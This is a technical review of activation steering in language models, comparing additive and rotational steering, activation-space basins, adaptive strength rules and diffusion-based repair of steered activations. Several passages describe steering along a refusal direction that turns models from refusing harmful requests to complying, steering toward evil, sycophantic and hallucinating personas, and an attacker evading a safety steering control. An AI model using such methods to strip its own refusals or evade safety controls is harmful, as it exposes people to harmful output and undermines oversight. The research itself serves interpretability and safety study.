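An image decoder turns a longer latent into stronger colours. In a language model, however, each transformer block normalises its input, so the extra length has no effect until the block adds its output back to the residual stream.

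You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, give the growth caused by adding a steering vector $v$ of length 1 with strength $\alpha$:

$$\frac{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}=\sqrt{1+\frac{2\alpha\,v\cdot h+\alpha^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}}.$$

Adding a vector that is perpendicular to $h$ and three times as long turns the activation by $\arctan 3$, or 72 degrees, and multiplies its length by $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The next block receives the same input as if the activation had only turned, but it adds its output to a stream more than three times as long, so an output of fixed size is about a third as large relative to the stream. For example, an update half as long as the original $h$ and perpendicular to the stream would turn an unsteered stream by 27 degrees but the steered one by only 9. The later blocks therefore have less influence on the model's output. Taimeskhanov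 and colleagues proved that as the steering strength goes to infinity, the output stops depending on the prompt.

Rotating $h$ by 72 degrees gives the same direction and leaves the later blocks with their full weight.

The effect of a given $\alpha$ also depends on the layer and the model. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found that activations grow longer with depth, so a strength that suits one layer can be too weak or too strong at another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that activations are also longer in larger models, and sets the strength in proportion to the activation's length, $\alpha=c\lVert h\rVert$. This makes strengths comparable, but steering can still lengthen the activation. At $c=3$, the activation in the example grows by a factor of 3.16.

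### Rotating within a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen rotate activations within one plane, the same for every token and layer. One axis, $b_1$, is the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, which serves as a direction for refusal. They compute this direction at many layers and keep the one most similar to the rest. The other axis, $b_2$, captures how the direction varies between layers. Rotation by an angle $\phi$ multiplies the activation by

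$$R=I-(b_1b_1^\top+b_2b_2^\top)+[\,b_1\;b_2\,]\begin{bmatrix}\cos\phi&-\sin\phi\\ \sin\phi&\cos\phi\end{bmatrix}[\,b_1\;b_2\,]^\top.$$

The first two terms keep everything outside the plane, and the last turns the part inside it. In practice they choose a target angle $\theta$ and move every activation there:

$$h'=h-h_P+\lVert h_P\rVert\,(\cos\theta\;b_1+\sin\theta\;b_2),$$

where $h_P$ is the part of $h$ in the plane. They apply this to the normalised input of each attention and feed-forward block, without editing the residual stream itself.

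This can keep the disturbance small even when the rotation angle is large. If the part in the plane is 20 percent as long as the whole activation $h$, a half-turn within the plane changes the direction of $h$ by only 23 degrees.

They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 104 harmful requests, at every 10 degrees around the circle. They used an adaptive version that rotates only activations with a positive component along the refusal direction. Over the full circle, the models went from refusing to complying and back to refusing, with the weakest effect in Gemma 2. Scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed close to normal, except for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, whose accuracy dropped between 160 and 280 degrees.

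When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation instead, the larger models still wrote coherent text at every angle. But two 3-billion-parameter models produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, including refusals in Chinese to English requests, even though the rotation preserved the activations' length. Vu and Nguyen suggest that smaller models have other features mixed into the same plane.

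### Rotating toward a target

You and colleagues instead rotate in the plane that contains both the activation and the steering vector. Let $\hat h=h/\lVert h\rVert$, and let $\theta$ be its angle from the unit vector $v$. A number $t$ between 0 and 1 sets how far to turn:

$$h'=\lVert h\rVert\left[\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat h+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v\right].$$

At $t=0$ the activation is unchanged. At $t=1$ it points exactly along $v$, so the only information it retains about the text is in the activation's length. Later layers could then recover the context only by attending to tokens that were not steered. Rotation reaches this state at $t=1$, whereas adding a vector reaches it only at infinite strength.

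They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised multiple-choice accuracy from 34.2 to 50.0 percent, while the better of two additive methods reached 37.7. For written answers, they multiplied the share judged true by the share judged informative. The method raised this product from 48.2 to 54.6 percent, compared with 49.7 for the better additive method.

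The comparison doesn't isolate rotation, because the method also has a gate that leaves some tokens unsteered. But rotation without the gate also did well. You et al. measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a set of activations uses. Strong steering lowers it by making activations more alike. At the same loss of rank, multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation than with addition.

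Stronger rotation made answers more truthful but less informative. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered answers were true 37.9 percent of the time and informative 95.8 percent of the time. At a strength setting of 0.5, these figures were 59.2 and 91.7 percent. At the maximum setting of 1, they were 96.9 and 11.7 percent, so the model had become truthful mainly by giving uninformative answers. Multiple-choice accuracy was also highest at this setting, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem. The loss of information occurred even though rotation exactly preserved the length of each activation.

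### Do concepts lie in the direction alone?

Rotation assumes that an activation's length carries no information about the concept. You et al. found that activations for true and false answers differed in average length by less than 1 percent at every layer.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the assumption more thoroughly. They trained linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (on two datasets) from the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One classifier received the full activation, another the activation scaled to length 1, and a third only the length. On movie-review sentences, with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, these classifiers scored 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 percent respectively. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, removing the length changed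 accuracy by less than one percentage point, and classifiers given only the length scored between 45 and 58 percent, close to guessing.

This is strong evidence that these concepts can be read from direction, but it doesn't show that the angle to a single steering vector determines what the model will do. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* finds that results differ between samples even when the steering vector is well aligned with the concept. It attributes this to the part of the activation perpendicular to the vector, which can help or hinder the concept in ways that the difference between prompts does not reveal.

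Aparin and Gaintseva also showed that fluency depends on the part of an activation's direction that isn't set by its angle to the steering vector. They kept that angle and the activation's length fixed and rotated only the rest. A rotation of 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, raised perplexity by about 22 percent. Rotating toward directions in which activations normally vary a lot did more harm than rotating toward random ones, though they tried only a few of each.

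### Should the length stay fixed?

A common argument for preserving an activation's length is that activations at a given layer have similar lengths, so they lie near a sphere. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports this for the last token in four models and bases its method on it.

Aparin and Gaintseva found that whether representations have similar lengths, and so lie near a shared sphere, depends on the model and on which tokens one counts. Three quarters of the way through the network, the length of the last prompt token's representation had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 percent of the average in Llama and Qwen models, but 53 percent in Gemma 2. Over all prompt tokens, the figure was about 100 percent in Gemma 2 and between 126 and 479 percent in the other models, partly because the first token's representation can be extremely long. A shared sphere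 therefore can't justify rotation methods in general, but they don't need one, because they restore each token's own length.

Direct comparisons have given mixed results on whether keeping the representation's length helps. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found that a spherical update defended a model against harmful prompts better than a matched additive one. Aparin and Gaintseva found the opposite for fluency under strong steering.

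Their experiment separated the two effects by setting a target cosine $\gamma$ between the steered activation and the steering vector. (This $\gamma$ is a cosine, not the angle used in the image algorithm.) Let $c$ be the cosine before steering. Ordinary addition reaches the target if the strength for each token is

$$\alpha=\lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}-c\right).$$

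For an activation at right angles to the vector and a target of 0.7, this gives $\alpha=0.98\lVert h\rVert$ and makes the activation 40 percent longer. Rotation to the same target produces the same direction at the original length. The two methods performed similarly at low targets, but at high targets addition gave much lower perplexity and kept more of the model's accuracy on MMLU.

They then rotated activations and multiplied their length by a fixed factor. The table compares the original length with one 20 percent longer. The second column shows how far an activation rotates if it starts at right angles to the steering vector. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model.

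| $\gamma$ | Turn | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task gain, same length | Task gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At $\gamma=0.7$, the longer activations gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has room for both the concept and the context. That explanation is hard to reconcile with normalisation, which gives the next block the same input at either length. The earlier example suggests another possibility. A block may produce harmful output when it receives an unfamiliar direction, and a longer stream gives that output less weight. The dilution that makes a model ignore its prompt could therefore also limit the harm from bad updates.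 Nobody seems to have tested this second explanation.

In their experiments, renormalising after ordinary addition made little difference, while rotating every token by the same angle raised perplexity much more than addition did. Both methods preserve length, so how the rotation is distributed over tokens seems to matter more than preserving length. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) similarly argues that setting one target cosine for every token produces the largest rotations in the tokens least related to the concept.

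### Large angles

Length matters much less than the size of the turn. In the table, 20 percent more length cuts perplexity by a factor of 1.8 at $\gamma=0.7$, but leaves it more than 80 times the normal value, and text at that level is useless. Increasing the turn from 17 to 44 degrees at the original length raises perplexity almost ninetyfold. The 72-degree turn in the earlier example is far larger than any that worked here.

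Larger models were not safer. At $\gamma=0.7$ and the original length, perplexity in the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 453 times normal, well above the average, whereas Vu and Nguyen found that the smallest models were the fragile ones. They rotate only the part of an activation that lies in a fixed plane, so the two results don't directly conflict, but an angle that is safe under one method may not be safe under another.

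Rotation can't prevent this damage, because an activation of ordinary length can still point in a direction that no ordinary text produces. In a space with thousands of dimensions, ordinary activations can occupy a tiny part of the sphere. The shortest path between two directions may leave that part well before it reaches the target, so some later methods steer along curved paths fitted to real activations.

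## Setting steering strength for each input and each step

The methods so far require the user to choose one strength or angle for all prompts. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured how a model's later layers respond to a change in its activations, and used this to set the strength separately for each token. They also found signs that later layers partly undo such changes, much as a good score function returns a diffusion sample to its class.

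### A circle of activations

To explore the space around an activation $x$, Finlayson and colleagues pick a direction $u$ at right angles to it and draw a circle of activations, all as long as $x$:

$$\gamma(\theta)=\lVert x\rVert\,(\hat x\cos\theta+u\sin\theta).$$

At $\theta=0$ the point is $x$, at 90 degrees it lies along $u$, and at 180 degrees it is $-x$. They send every point through one or more of the model's layers, which turns the circle into a distorted loop, and measure norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Speed is the distance the output moves divided by the change in angle, for a small change. For example, if a turn of 0.01 radians moves the output by 0.3, the speed is 30.

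The layers squeeze neighbouring activations together, relative to the rest of the circle, where the speed is low, and spread them apart where it is high. A basin is a low-speed stretch between two high-speed barriers. The term comes from dynamical systems, where everything in a basin eventually settles at the same point. Here, the activations in a basin may not meet, because they pass through only a few layers.

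(A straight line would be the more obvious probe. But activations far along a line become so long that the layers barely change them, for the same reason that very strong steering makes the output stop changing.)

### Real activations and imitations

On Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, real activations lie in a region where norms grow modestly, surrounded by one where they grow much more. To test whether the mean and covariance of real activations explain this, Finlayson and colleagues sampled synthetic activations from a Gaussian distribution that matched both. The synthetic activations landed in the same low-growth region, but many layers shortened them, while real activations usually get longer. The shortening is surprising because it requires a block to add an update that points against the activation, and two vectors in thousands of dimensions rarely oppose each other by chance.

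At each model's best layer, norm growth separated real activations from imitations with a score between 0.965 and 0.997. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen real activation ranks above a randomly chosen imitation, so guessing would score 0.5. Near the end of the network, the score fell close to 0.5 in Llama and Qwen.

A circle through two real activations usually crosses a speed barrier between them, while two Gaussian imitations usually share one basin. The barrier's height distinguished real pairs from Gaussian pairs with a score of 0.94 to 0.98. This difference appears only after several layers. So a mean and a covariance do not describe where real activations lie, which matters for steering rules that rely on these two statistics.

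### How later layers respond to a push

Finlayson and colleagues also inserted imitation activations at one layer of Llama and followed them through the rest of the network. The imitations' norm growth gradually approached that of real activations, which suggests that the layers were moving them into more typical regions of activation space.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that small disturbances barely change what the later layers compute, and that this protection is weaker along a single concept direction than along a mixture of two. They describe the effect of a disturbance by its parts $a$ and $b$ along two concept directions, as a function of

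$$\big(|a|^p+|b|^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

If $p=2$, a push of length 1 counts the same whether it follows one direction or splits evenly between two perpendicular ones, but if $p=4$, the split push counts as only 0.84. The measurements fit a $p$ above 2, as one would expect from a network that removes faint traces of many concepts but keeps a strong signal for one.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions, most strongly on tokens whose meaning depends on context. The paper suggests that this is why steering needs such extreme amplification of a feature, since the next layer may remove most of a smaller change.

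The model may not recover what the activation encoded about the text, because a corrected activation can be ordinary and still belong to a different conversation. The correction also has limits. In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, turning an activation 44 degrees toward a concept made the text useless, even though the speed barriers along random directions lie about 90 degrees from a real activation. The weaker protection along concept directions may explain part of this difference.

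### Moving activations from one basin to another

If real activations lie in separate basins, steering might work by moving an activation across the barrier between them. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction, one containing activations from helpful answers and the other containing activations from refusals. When they asked "Why is the sky blue?" and pushed only the first token of the answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the following tokens tended to lie in that basin without further steering. This example does not show how often such a push works.

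They used English and Chinese because they could count the tokens in each language. They subtracted the average activation on English Wikipedia from the average on Chinese Wikipedia, at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, and added the difference to activations on English text. Along this direction, activations in the first basin led to English tokens and those in the second led to Chinese tokens.

To set the strength for each token, they therefore search along the steering direction for the deepest speed minimum outside the token's own basin and choose the $\alpha$ that reaches it, up to a maximum. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, the output is usually Chinese already, and they don't steer the token. If they find no second basin, which happened for less than 0.5 percent of tokens, they use a fixed strength tuned in advance.

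The table gives the percentage of most-probable next tokens in each script, over 10,000 positions from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. Punctuation and other neutral tokens make up the rest.

| Strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, web | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $\alpha=1$ | 17.16 | 18.74 | 59.23 | 58.61 |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.18 | 8.18 | 68.07 | 74.81 |
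| Basin rule | 10.55 | 6.61 | 69.10 | 77.94 |
| Best possible for each token | 4.43 | 3.92 | 79.13 | 82.36 |

On web text, the basin rule gave 19 percent fewer non-Chinese tokens than the tuned fixed strength and 4 percent more Chinese ones. On Wikipedia, where the fixed strength was tuned, the improvements were only 6 and 2 percent. A rule that does better on unfamiliar text is useful because a tuned strength often fails there. But the last row shows that the basin rule achieved about 37 percent of the possible reduction in non-Chinese tokens on web text and 9 percent on Wikipedia, so the speed minimum is only a rough guide to the best strength.

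The test also checks only the script of a single token, so it doesn't measure whether a longer Chinese text would make sense. And the search takes computation, because it runs many points on a circle through several layers for every steered token.

### Staying among the target's activations

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use the largest strength that keeps the activation among those the model produces when it already shows the desired behaviour. They collect activations from the last token of such prompts and reduce them to the few directions that hold 40 percent of the variance. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance $d$ from the average, which counts in standard deviations and allows for correlations. The rule is

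$$\alpha=\max\{\alpha:\; d(h+\alpha v)\le d_{95}\},$$

where 95 percent of the collected activations lie within $d_{95}$.

Because $d^2$ is quadratic in $\alpha$, the strength can be calculated directly. In a two-dimensional example, the target activations are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $d_{95}=2.45$. An activation at $(-4,1)$ with steering vector $(2,0)$ has to satisfy $(-4+2\alpha)^2+1\le 6$, so the largest strength is 3.12. This moves the activation through the middle of the target region, at $\alpha=2$, and out to the far edge. If the activation starts at $(-4,3)$ instead, no strength brings it within the limit. The method then uses $\alpha=2$, which brings the activation as close to the target mean as possible but leaves it outside the limit.

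Vogels and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their main score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects, and it is negative when steering makes the answers worse. Averaged over three tests with free-form answers, the method scored 0.55, compared with 0.32 for a fixed $\alpha$ of 1 and 0.27 for 1.5. Its perplexity was slightly higher, at 4.7 compared with 4.3 and 4.6.

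Some of this gain probably comes from steering harder. On Gemma 2 2B, the method's strength, averaged over layers and tokens, was 1.5 to 4 times the fixed setting of $\alpha=1$. The two strengths were closest on the refusal test, where the fixed strength did just as well (0.93 against 0.92) with lower perplexity. Comparing the method with a tuned fixed strength would help show how much of the gain comes from steering harder.

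Adapting the steering strength does not by itself prevent degradation. On the refusal test with Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity reached 27.5 with MERA, a rule based on a calibrated threshold, compared with 5.4 with In-Distribution Steering.

The limit does not constrain the activation in the directions that hold the other 60 percent of the variance, and the method applies a region measured on final prompt tokens to every token of the answer. The limit also relies only on a mean and a covariance. Finlayson and colleagues' Gaussian imitations of activations would pass such a test about 95 percent of the time, yet the model's layers process them differently from real activations.

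### Learning when to steer, and how much

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to recognise unwanted content, using 32 toxic sentences and 32 ordinary ones. Its output $g(h)$, between 0 and 1, scales the push:

$$h\leftarrow h+\lambda\,g(h)\,v.$$

The comparison used the lowest toxicity each method could reach without raising perplexity by more than 5 percent or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3 percent. Adding the gate to difference-of-means steering reduced toxicity from 13.7 to 8.6 percent on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 4.5 to 3.5 percent on Gemma 2 2B, and from 14.2 to 9.8 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B. The user still has to find the overall strength $\lambda$ by trial and error.

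Gating protects text that needs no steering but does much less for text that needs it. One experiment steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. Ordinary steering turned the opening of a fairy tale into a remark about computer code, while the gated version continued the story at twice the nominal strength. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model avoided the fruit but wrote nonsense about text files.

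The same gate worked in an image generator, where the aim was to blur only pictures containing a chosen object. Plain steering blurred every picture, while gated steering mostly left the others unblurred.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength take any value, positive or negative:

$$\alpha=c\cdot h+c_0.$$

They learn $c$ and $c_0$ for each block from ten example answers per task and leave the steering direction fixed. This table gives average accuracy on eleven tasks, with 50 test prompts each:

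| Model | Fixed $\alpha$ | Gate | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.1 | 67.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 76.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 75.4 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3 | 49.0 | 58.9 |

The results varied by task. Accuracy on school arithmetic, where the aim was step-by-step reasoning, rose from 42 to 76 percent. Sentiment barely changed, and the score on a pompous vocabulary task fell from 82 to 77 percent. Learning the strength took about 3 minutes on Qwen, compared with an hour to search for a fixed one.

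The gate hardly helped here, perhaps because every test prompt needed steering. The toxicity experiment also measured damage to ordinary text, which a gate prevents.

Better-chosen strengths account for only part of the contextual gain. Because $\alpha$ is linear in $h$, the method is a rank-one weight change, like the simplest LoRA with a fixed output direction, and $c$ can learn a good deal about the task. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the steering vector with a random direction, Qwen still scored 72.4, compared with 65.1 for a proper vector at fixed strength. On the other three models, the random direction scored below the fixed-strength vector. The rule also sets no upper bound on $\alpha$.

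### Guiding only in the middle of sampling

In diffusion models, we can also choose the noise levels at which to steer. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) introduced the on-off rule that later matched Gibbs-like guidance. In a one-dimensional example with exact denoisers, guidance at $\omega=5$ throughout sampling lost one of two modes almost entirely. Turning guidance off at high noise restored the lost mode, whereas doing so at low noise changed little.

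On ImageNet, the largest model tested reached an FID of 1.40 with guidance in only 6 of 32 steps, compared with 1.81 for constant guidance. Restricting guidance to those steps also allowed it to be stronger, with the best scale rising from 0.2 to 1. Fading guidance in and out worked no better than switching it on and off abruptly. Changing guidance one step at a time showed too little harm to explain the total, which suggests that the harm builds up over consecutive steps.

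They searched over the interval's two ends and the scale, and the best interval depended on the measure. The best interval by FID covered noise levels from 0.19 to 1.61, while the best by DINOv2 distance covered 0.60 to 5.00. Measures also conflict in Jin and colleagues' results. With ten evaluations per image at $\omega=8$, an on-off interval had a better FID than their gradual schedule (28.4 against 30.3), but a worse ImageReward (0.72 against 0.93). At $\omega=2$, even constant guidance had a better ImageReward than the interval (0.89 against 0.60).

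Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, replace this search with a calculation. The user names a target scale $\omega_*$, and the program adjusts the guidance at every step to bring the sampler's actual output distribution $q$ closer to the tilted distribution for that scale. This means minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x\mid c)\,\|\,p(x)\big)-(1+\omega_*)\,\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(c\mid x)\big].$$

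The first term penalises moving away from ordinary images, and the second rewards matching the caption. Nobody can compute $q$ directly, so the researchers rewrote both terms as sums along the sampling path that require only samples and scores. On four image models, the learned schedules matched captions or labels better than constant guidance at a similar FID. But the user still has to choose the amount of guidance that the schedules spread over the steps.

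### Timing in language models

In an ordinary language model, timing means choosing which tokens to steer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) studies steering at full strength for the first few tokens and then stopping, as well as strengths that decay linearly or exponentially. Early steering might be enough because each later token depends on the answer so far, as the refusal experiment suggests.

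Diffusion language models are closer to image generators because they denoise a whole text together in many steps. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on four such models and tracked when the features for a text's topic, sentiment and style appeared. In the small model MDLM, half of the growth in topic features came within the first 2 percent of the steps, and half of the growth in sentiment features came within the first 23 percent. In DREAM, a larger model that started from an ordinary language model, all three kinds of features appeared in the last quarter of the steps.

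Some methods steer most strongly while the relevant features are growing fastest. Suppose that a push $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ changes the attribute by $s_t\alpha_t$ and does damage $\tfrac12c_t\alpha_t^2$, an approximation for small strengths like the quadratic law for cross-entropy. For a given total damage, the best schedule has $\alpha_t\propto s_t/c_t$. With four steps that have equal $c_t$ and sensitivities $s_t$ of 3, 1, 0 and 0, this schedule has 1.58 times the effect of a uniform one. If the sensitivities were also equal, the uniform schedule would be the best one. In a real model $s_t$ and $c_t$ are unknown, so these methods use feature growth as a substitute.

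When Zhou and colleagues steered one attribute at a time on MDLM, the uniform and adaptive schedules both reached about 89 percent classifier confidence. Perplexity was 86 with the uniform schedule, 60 with the adaptive one, and 46 without steering. Across all models, the adaptive schedule gave better text in 82 percent of comparisons at equal confidence. But it gave higher confidence in only 47 percent of comparisons at equal quality, perhaps because confidence had often reached its ceiling.

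DREAM was the main exception. Steering several attributes at once lowered its fluency from 3.75 to 1.34 on a five-point scale with the adaptive schedule, and to 1.69 with the uniform one. For another model, LLaDA, perplexity had to be dropped as a measure because strong steering produced repetitive text that scored deceptively well.

The best times to steer differ between images and text. Early guidance does the most harm in the image experiments, while the earliest steps are the most useful for setting a topic in MDLM. But the idea of measuring when a property forms and steering mostly then applies to both. It also makes the strength easier to choose. Using one $\alpha$ for seven combinations of attributes lowered confidence by an average of 0.2 to 1.2 points with the adaptive schedule, depending on the model, and 1.4 to 9.2 points with the uniform schedule. Finding that $\alpha$ still involved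 trying every whole number from 1 to 20.

### Computing a limit in advance

In-Distribution Steering comes closest to setting a limit on strength before testing, because it needs only the current activation and a reference set. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses a simpler rule of the same kind. It averages the activations for requests the model accepts and, separately, for those it refuses, then measures the distance $r$ from the current activation to the nearer average. It sets the strength to $\alpha=r/\lVert v\rVert$, which scales the steering vector $v$ to length $r$.

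The paper treats everything within that distance as covered by its data. But $v$ may not point toward the nearer average, so the activation can land where there are no data. The formula also gives almost no push to a harmful request that lies close to the average of accepted requests, even though such a request needs a push toward refusal.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* adds a rule that reduces steering strength as prompts become less similar to the examples used to build the steering vector, and eventually turns steering off. That seems sensible for a safety control, though an attacker could avoid steering by writing an unusual prompt.

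The barrier on the far side of the target basin may also set an upper limit on steering strength. A program could locate this barrier for each token without generating any text, whereas Xu and colleagues' validity curve has to be fitted to outputs that steering has already damaged. Finlayson and colleagues did not test whether text degrades beyond the barrier. A test could raise $\alpha$ on many prompts until each output begins to loop or lose its meaning, then check whether the barrier, or the 95 percent distance, predicts that point better than a single fixed strength does. Nobody seems to have run this comparison, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave a principled rule for choosing the strength for each prompt to future work.

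## Repairing steered activations with a diffusion model

Luo and colleagues repair activations after steering has pushed them too far, whereas the methods in the last case try to prevent that. They trained a diffusion model on a language model's activations, then used it to make steered activations more ordinary. In tests with three kinds of steering vector, the repaired activations produced text that expressed more of a concept at the same fluency, although strong steering still damaged the text.

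### A diffusion model for activations

Luo and colleagues call their model a generative latent prior. To train it, they ran Llama models on web pages and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for a billion tokens. For an activation $z_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, the training program mixes in noise,

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\varepsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict $\varepsilon-z_0$, the velocity that leads from the clean activation to the noise. To generate an activation, a program starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and moves against the predicted velocity in small steps. This version of diffusion goes by the name of flow matching.

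The network is a stack of simple feedforward blocks that processes one token's activation at a time and receives no description of the text. The version for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters. For Llama 1B, Luo and colleagues trained four sizes, the largest with 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the language model has.

On Llama 1B, the training loss fell smoothly with the number of arithmetic operations $C$ spent on training:

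$$L(C)=0.52+435.1\,C^{-0.169}.$$

The loss falls slowly as computation grows. The gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52 halves each time $C$ grows 60-fold, so halving it twice takes 3,600 times the computation. Steering results improved along with the loss, which suggests that a better model of activations repairs them better.

### Checking the generated activations

Nobody can judge an activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues used indirect checks. One was the Fréchet distance (also used in FID) between 50,000 generated and 50,000 real activations. The first row shows the distance between two sets of real activations, the lowest value one could expect.

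| Activations compared with real ones | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Diffusion model (largest version) | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

On Llama 1B, the diffusion model comes fairly close to the minimum Fréchet distance. On Llama 8B, which two of the three steering tests use, it is only somewhat better than the sparse autoencoder, though the autoencoder had an easier task because it started from real activations while the diffusion model started from noise. The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, and Finlayson and colleagues found that a language model's layers process real activations differently from Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance.

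Luo and colleagues also tested how well the language model works with reconstructed activations. They mixed real activations with noise up to $t=0.5$, denoised them and put them back in the model. This raised the cross-entropy on web text by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. These are perplexity increases of about 5 and 22 percent.

The comparison depends on $t$, because with no noise the diffusion model would reproduce every activation perfectly. The figure of 0.0513 is more useful as a measure of the damage the repair does when applied to ordinary activations that don't need it, at the noise level Luo and colleagues used for steering.

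### The repair, line by line

The algorithm takes an activation $h$, a steering vector $v$ and a starting noise level $t_*$, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.5:

1. Steer as usual, giving $h+\alpha v$.
2. Subtract the average ordinary activation and divide each entry by its standard deviation, since the diffusion model works with activations in this form. Call the result $\tilde h$.
3. Mix it with fresh Gaussian noise, giving $z=(1-t_*)\,\tilde h+t_*\,\varepsilon$.
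4. Choose 20 evenly spaced times from $t_*$ down to 0, which leaves 19 steps between them.
5. At each step, run the diffusion model on $z$ to get a velocity, multiply it by the length of the step and subtract the result from $z$.
6. Undo the scaling from line 2 and put the activation back into the language model.

The idea comes from SDEdit, an image-editing method that adds noise to a crude edit and denoises it into a plausible picture. Gibbs-like guidance uses a similar loop for images.

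The noise level $t_*$ sets how much the repair can change the activation. At $t_*=0$ the activation stays the same. At $t_*=1$ noise replaces it completely, and the diffusion model generates a random activation unrelated to the text or the steering.

Gaussian activations show what happens between these extremes. Suppose that ordinary activations have a standard deviation of $s$ along some direction, in the units of line 2. With an exact denoiser and very small steps, the share of a push along that direction that survives the repair is, on average,

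$$\frac{(1-t_*)\,s}{\sqrt{(1-t_*)^2s^2+t_*^2}}.$$

| Ordinary spread $s$ | $t_*=0.25$ | $t_*=0.5$ | $t_*=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 98% | 86% |
| 1 | 95% | 71% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 10% | 3% |

The repair keeps a push along directions in which activations normally vary a lot and removes most of a push along directions in which they hardly vary. If the concept lies mainly in the high-variance directions and the damage comes from the low-variance ones, a middle value of $t_*$ removes the damage and keeps the concept. A higher value removes more of both and also erases more of what the activation encoded about the text.

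In this example, the surviving share does not depend on $\alpha$, so shrinking the steering vector along the low-variance directions once, in advance, would give the same average push without a diffusion model. Any further benefit must come from structure that a Gaussian lacks, such as separate clusters. Luo and colleagues compared the repair only with the original vectors, so it is unclear how much of their improvement this linear correction, which needs much less computation, would have achieved.

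Bringing a steered activation back onto the manifold can at most make it more typical. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt could produce. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so they reach only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and an activation shifted by a random vector of any size almost surely misses them all. The repaired activation almost surely misses them too, because it contains random noise. Steered activations almost surely miss these points even when the vector is too small to affect the output, so the damage must depend on how far an activation is from ordinary ones.

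### Three steering tests

Luo and colleagues tested the repair on three kinds of steering vector. In each test they raised the steering strength in steps and had a language model score every output for the concept and for fluency.

| | Features | Personas | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, chat version | Llama 1B |
| Steering vectors | 500 random sparse-autoencoder features | Evil, sycophantic and hallucinating | Positive sentiment |
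| Prompts | 5 instructions per feature | 20 questions per persona, 10 answers each | 100 neutral openings |
| Longest output | 128 tokens | 128 tokens | 20 tokens |

In the feature and persona tests, the repaired outputs expressed more of the concept at the same fluency. In the sentiment test, the average of the two scores rose with the computation spent on training the diffusion model. The persona test showed that the diffusion model trained on the base version of Llama 8B can also repair activations from a fine-tuned version. Steering with sparse autoencoders often fails, and the feature test suggests that some of these failures come from activations moving off-manifold, since the repair improved the results but can't fix a mismatch between a feature's label and its decoder vector.

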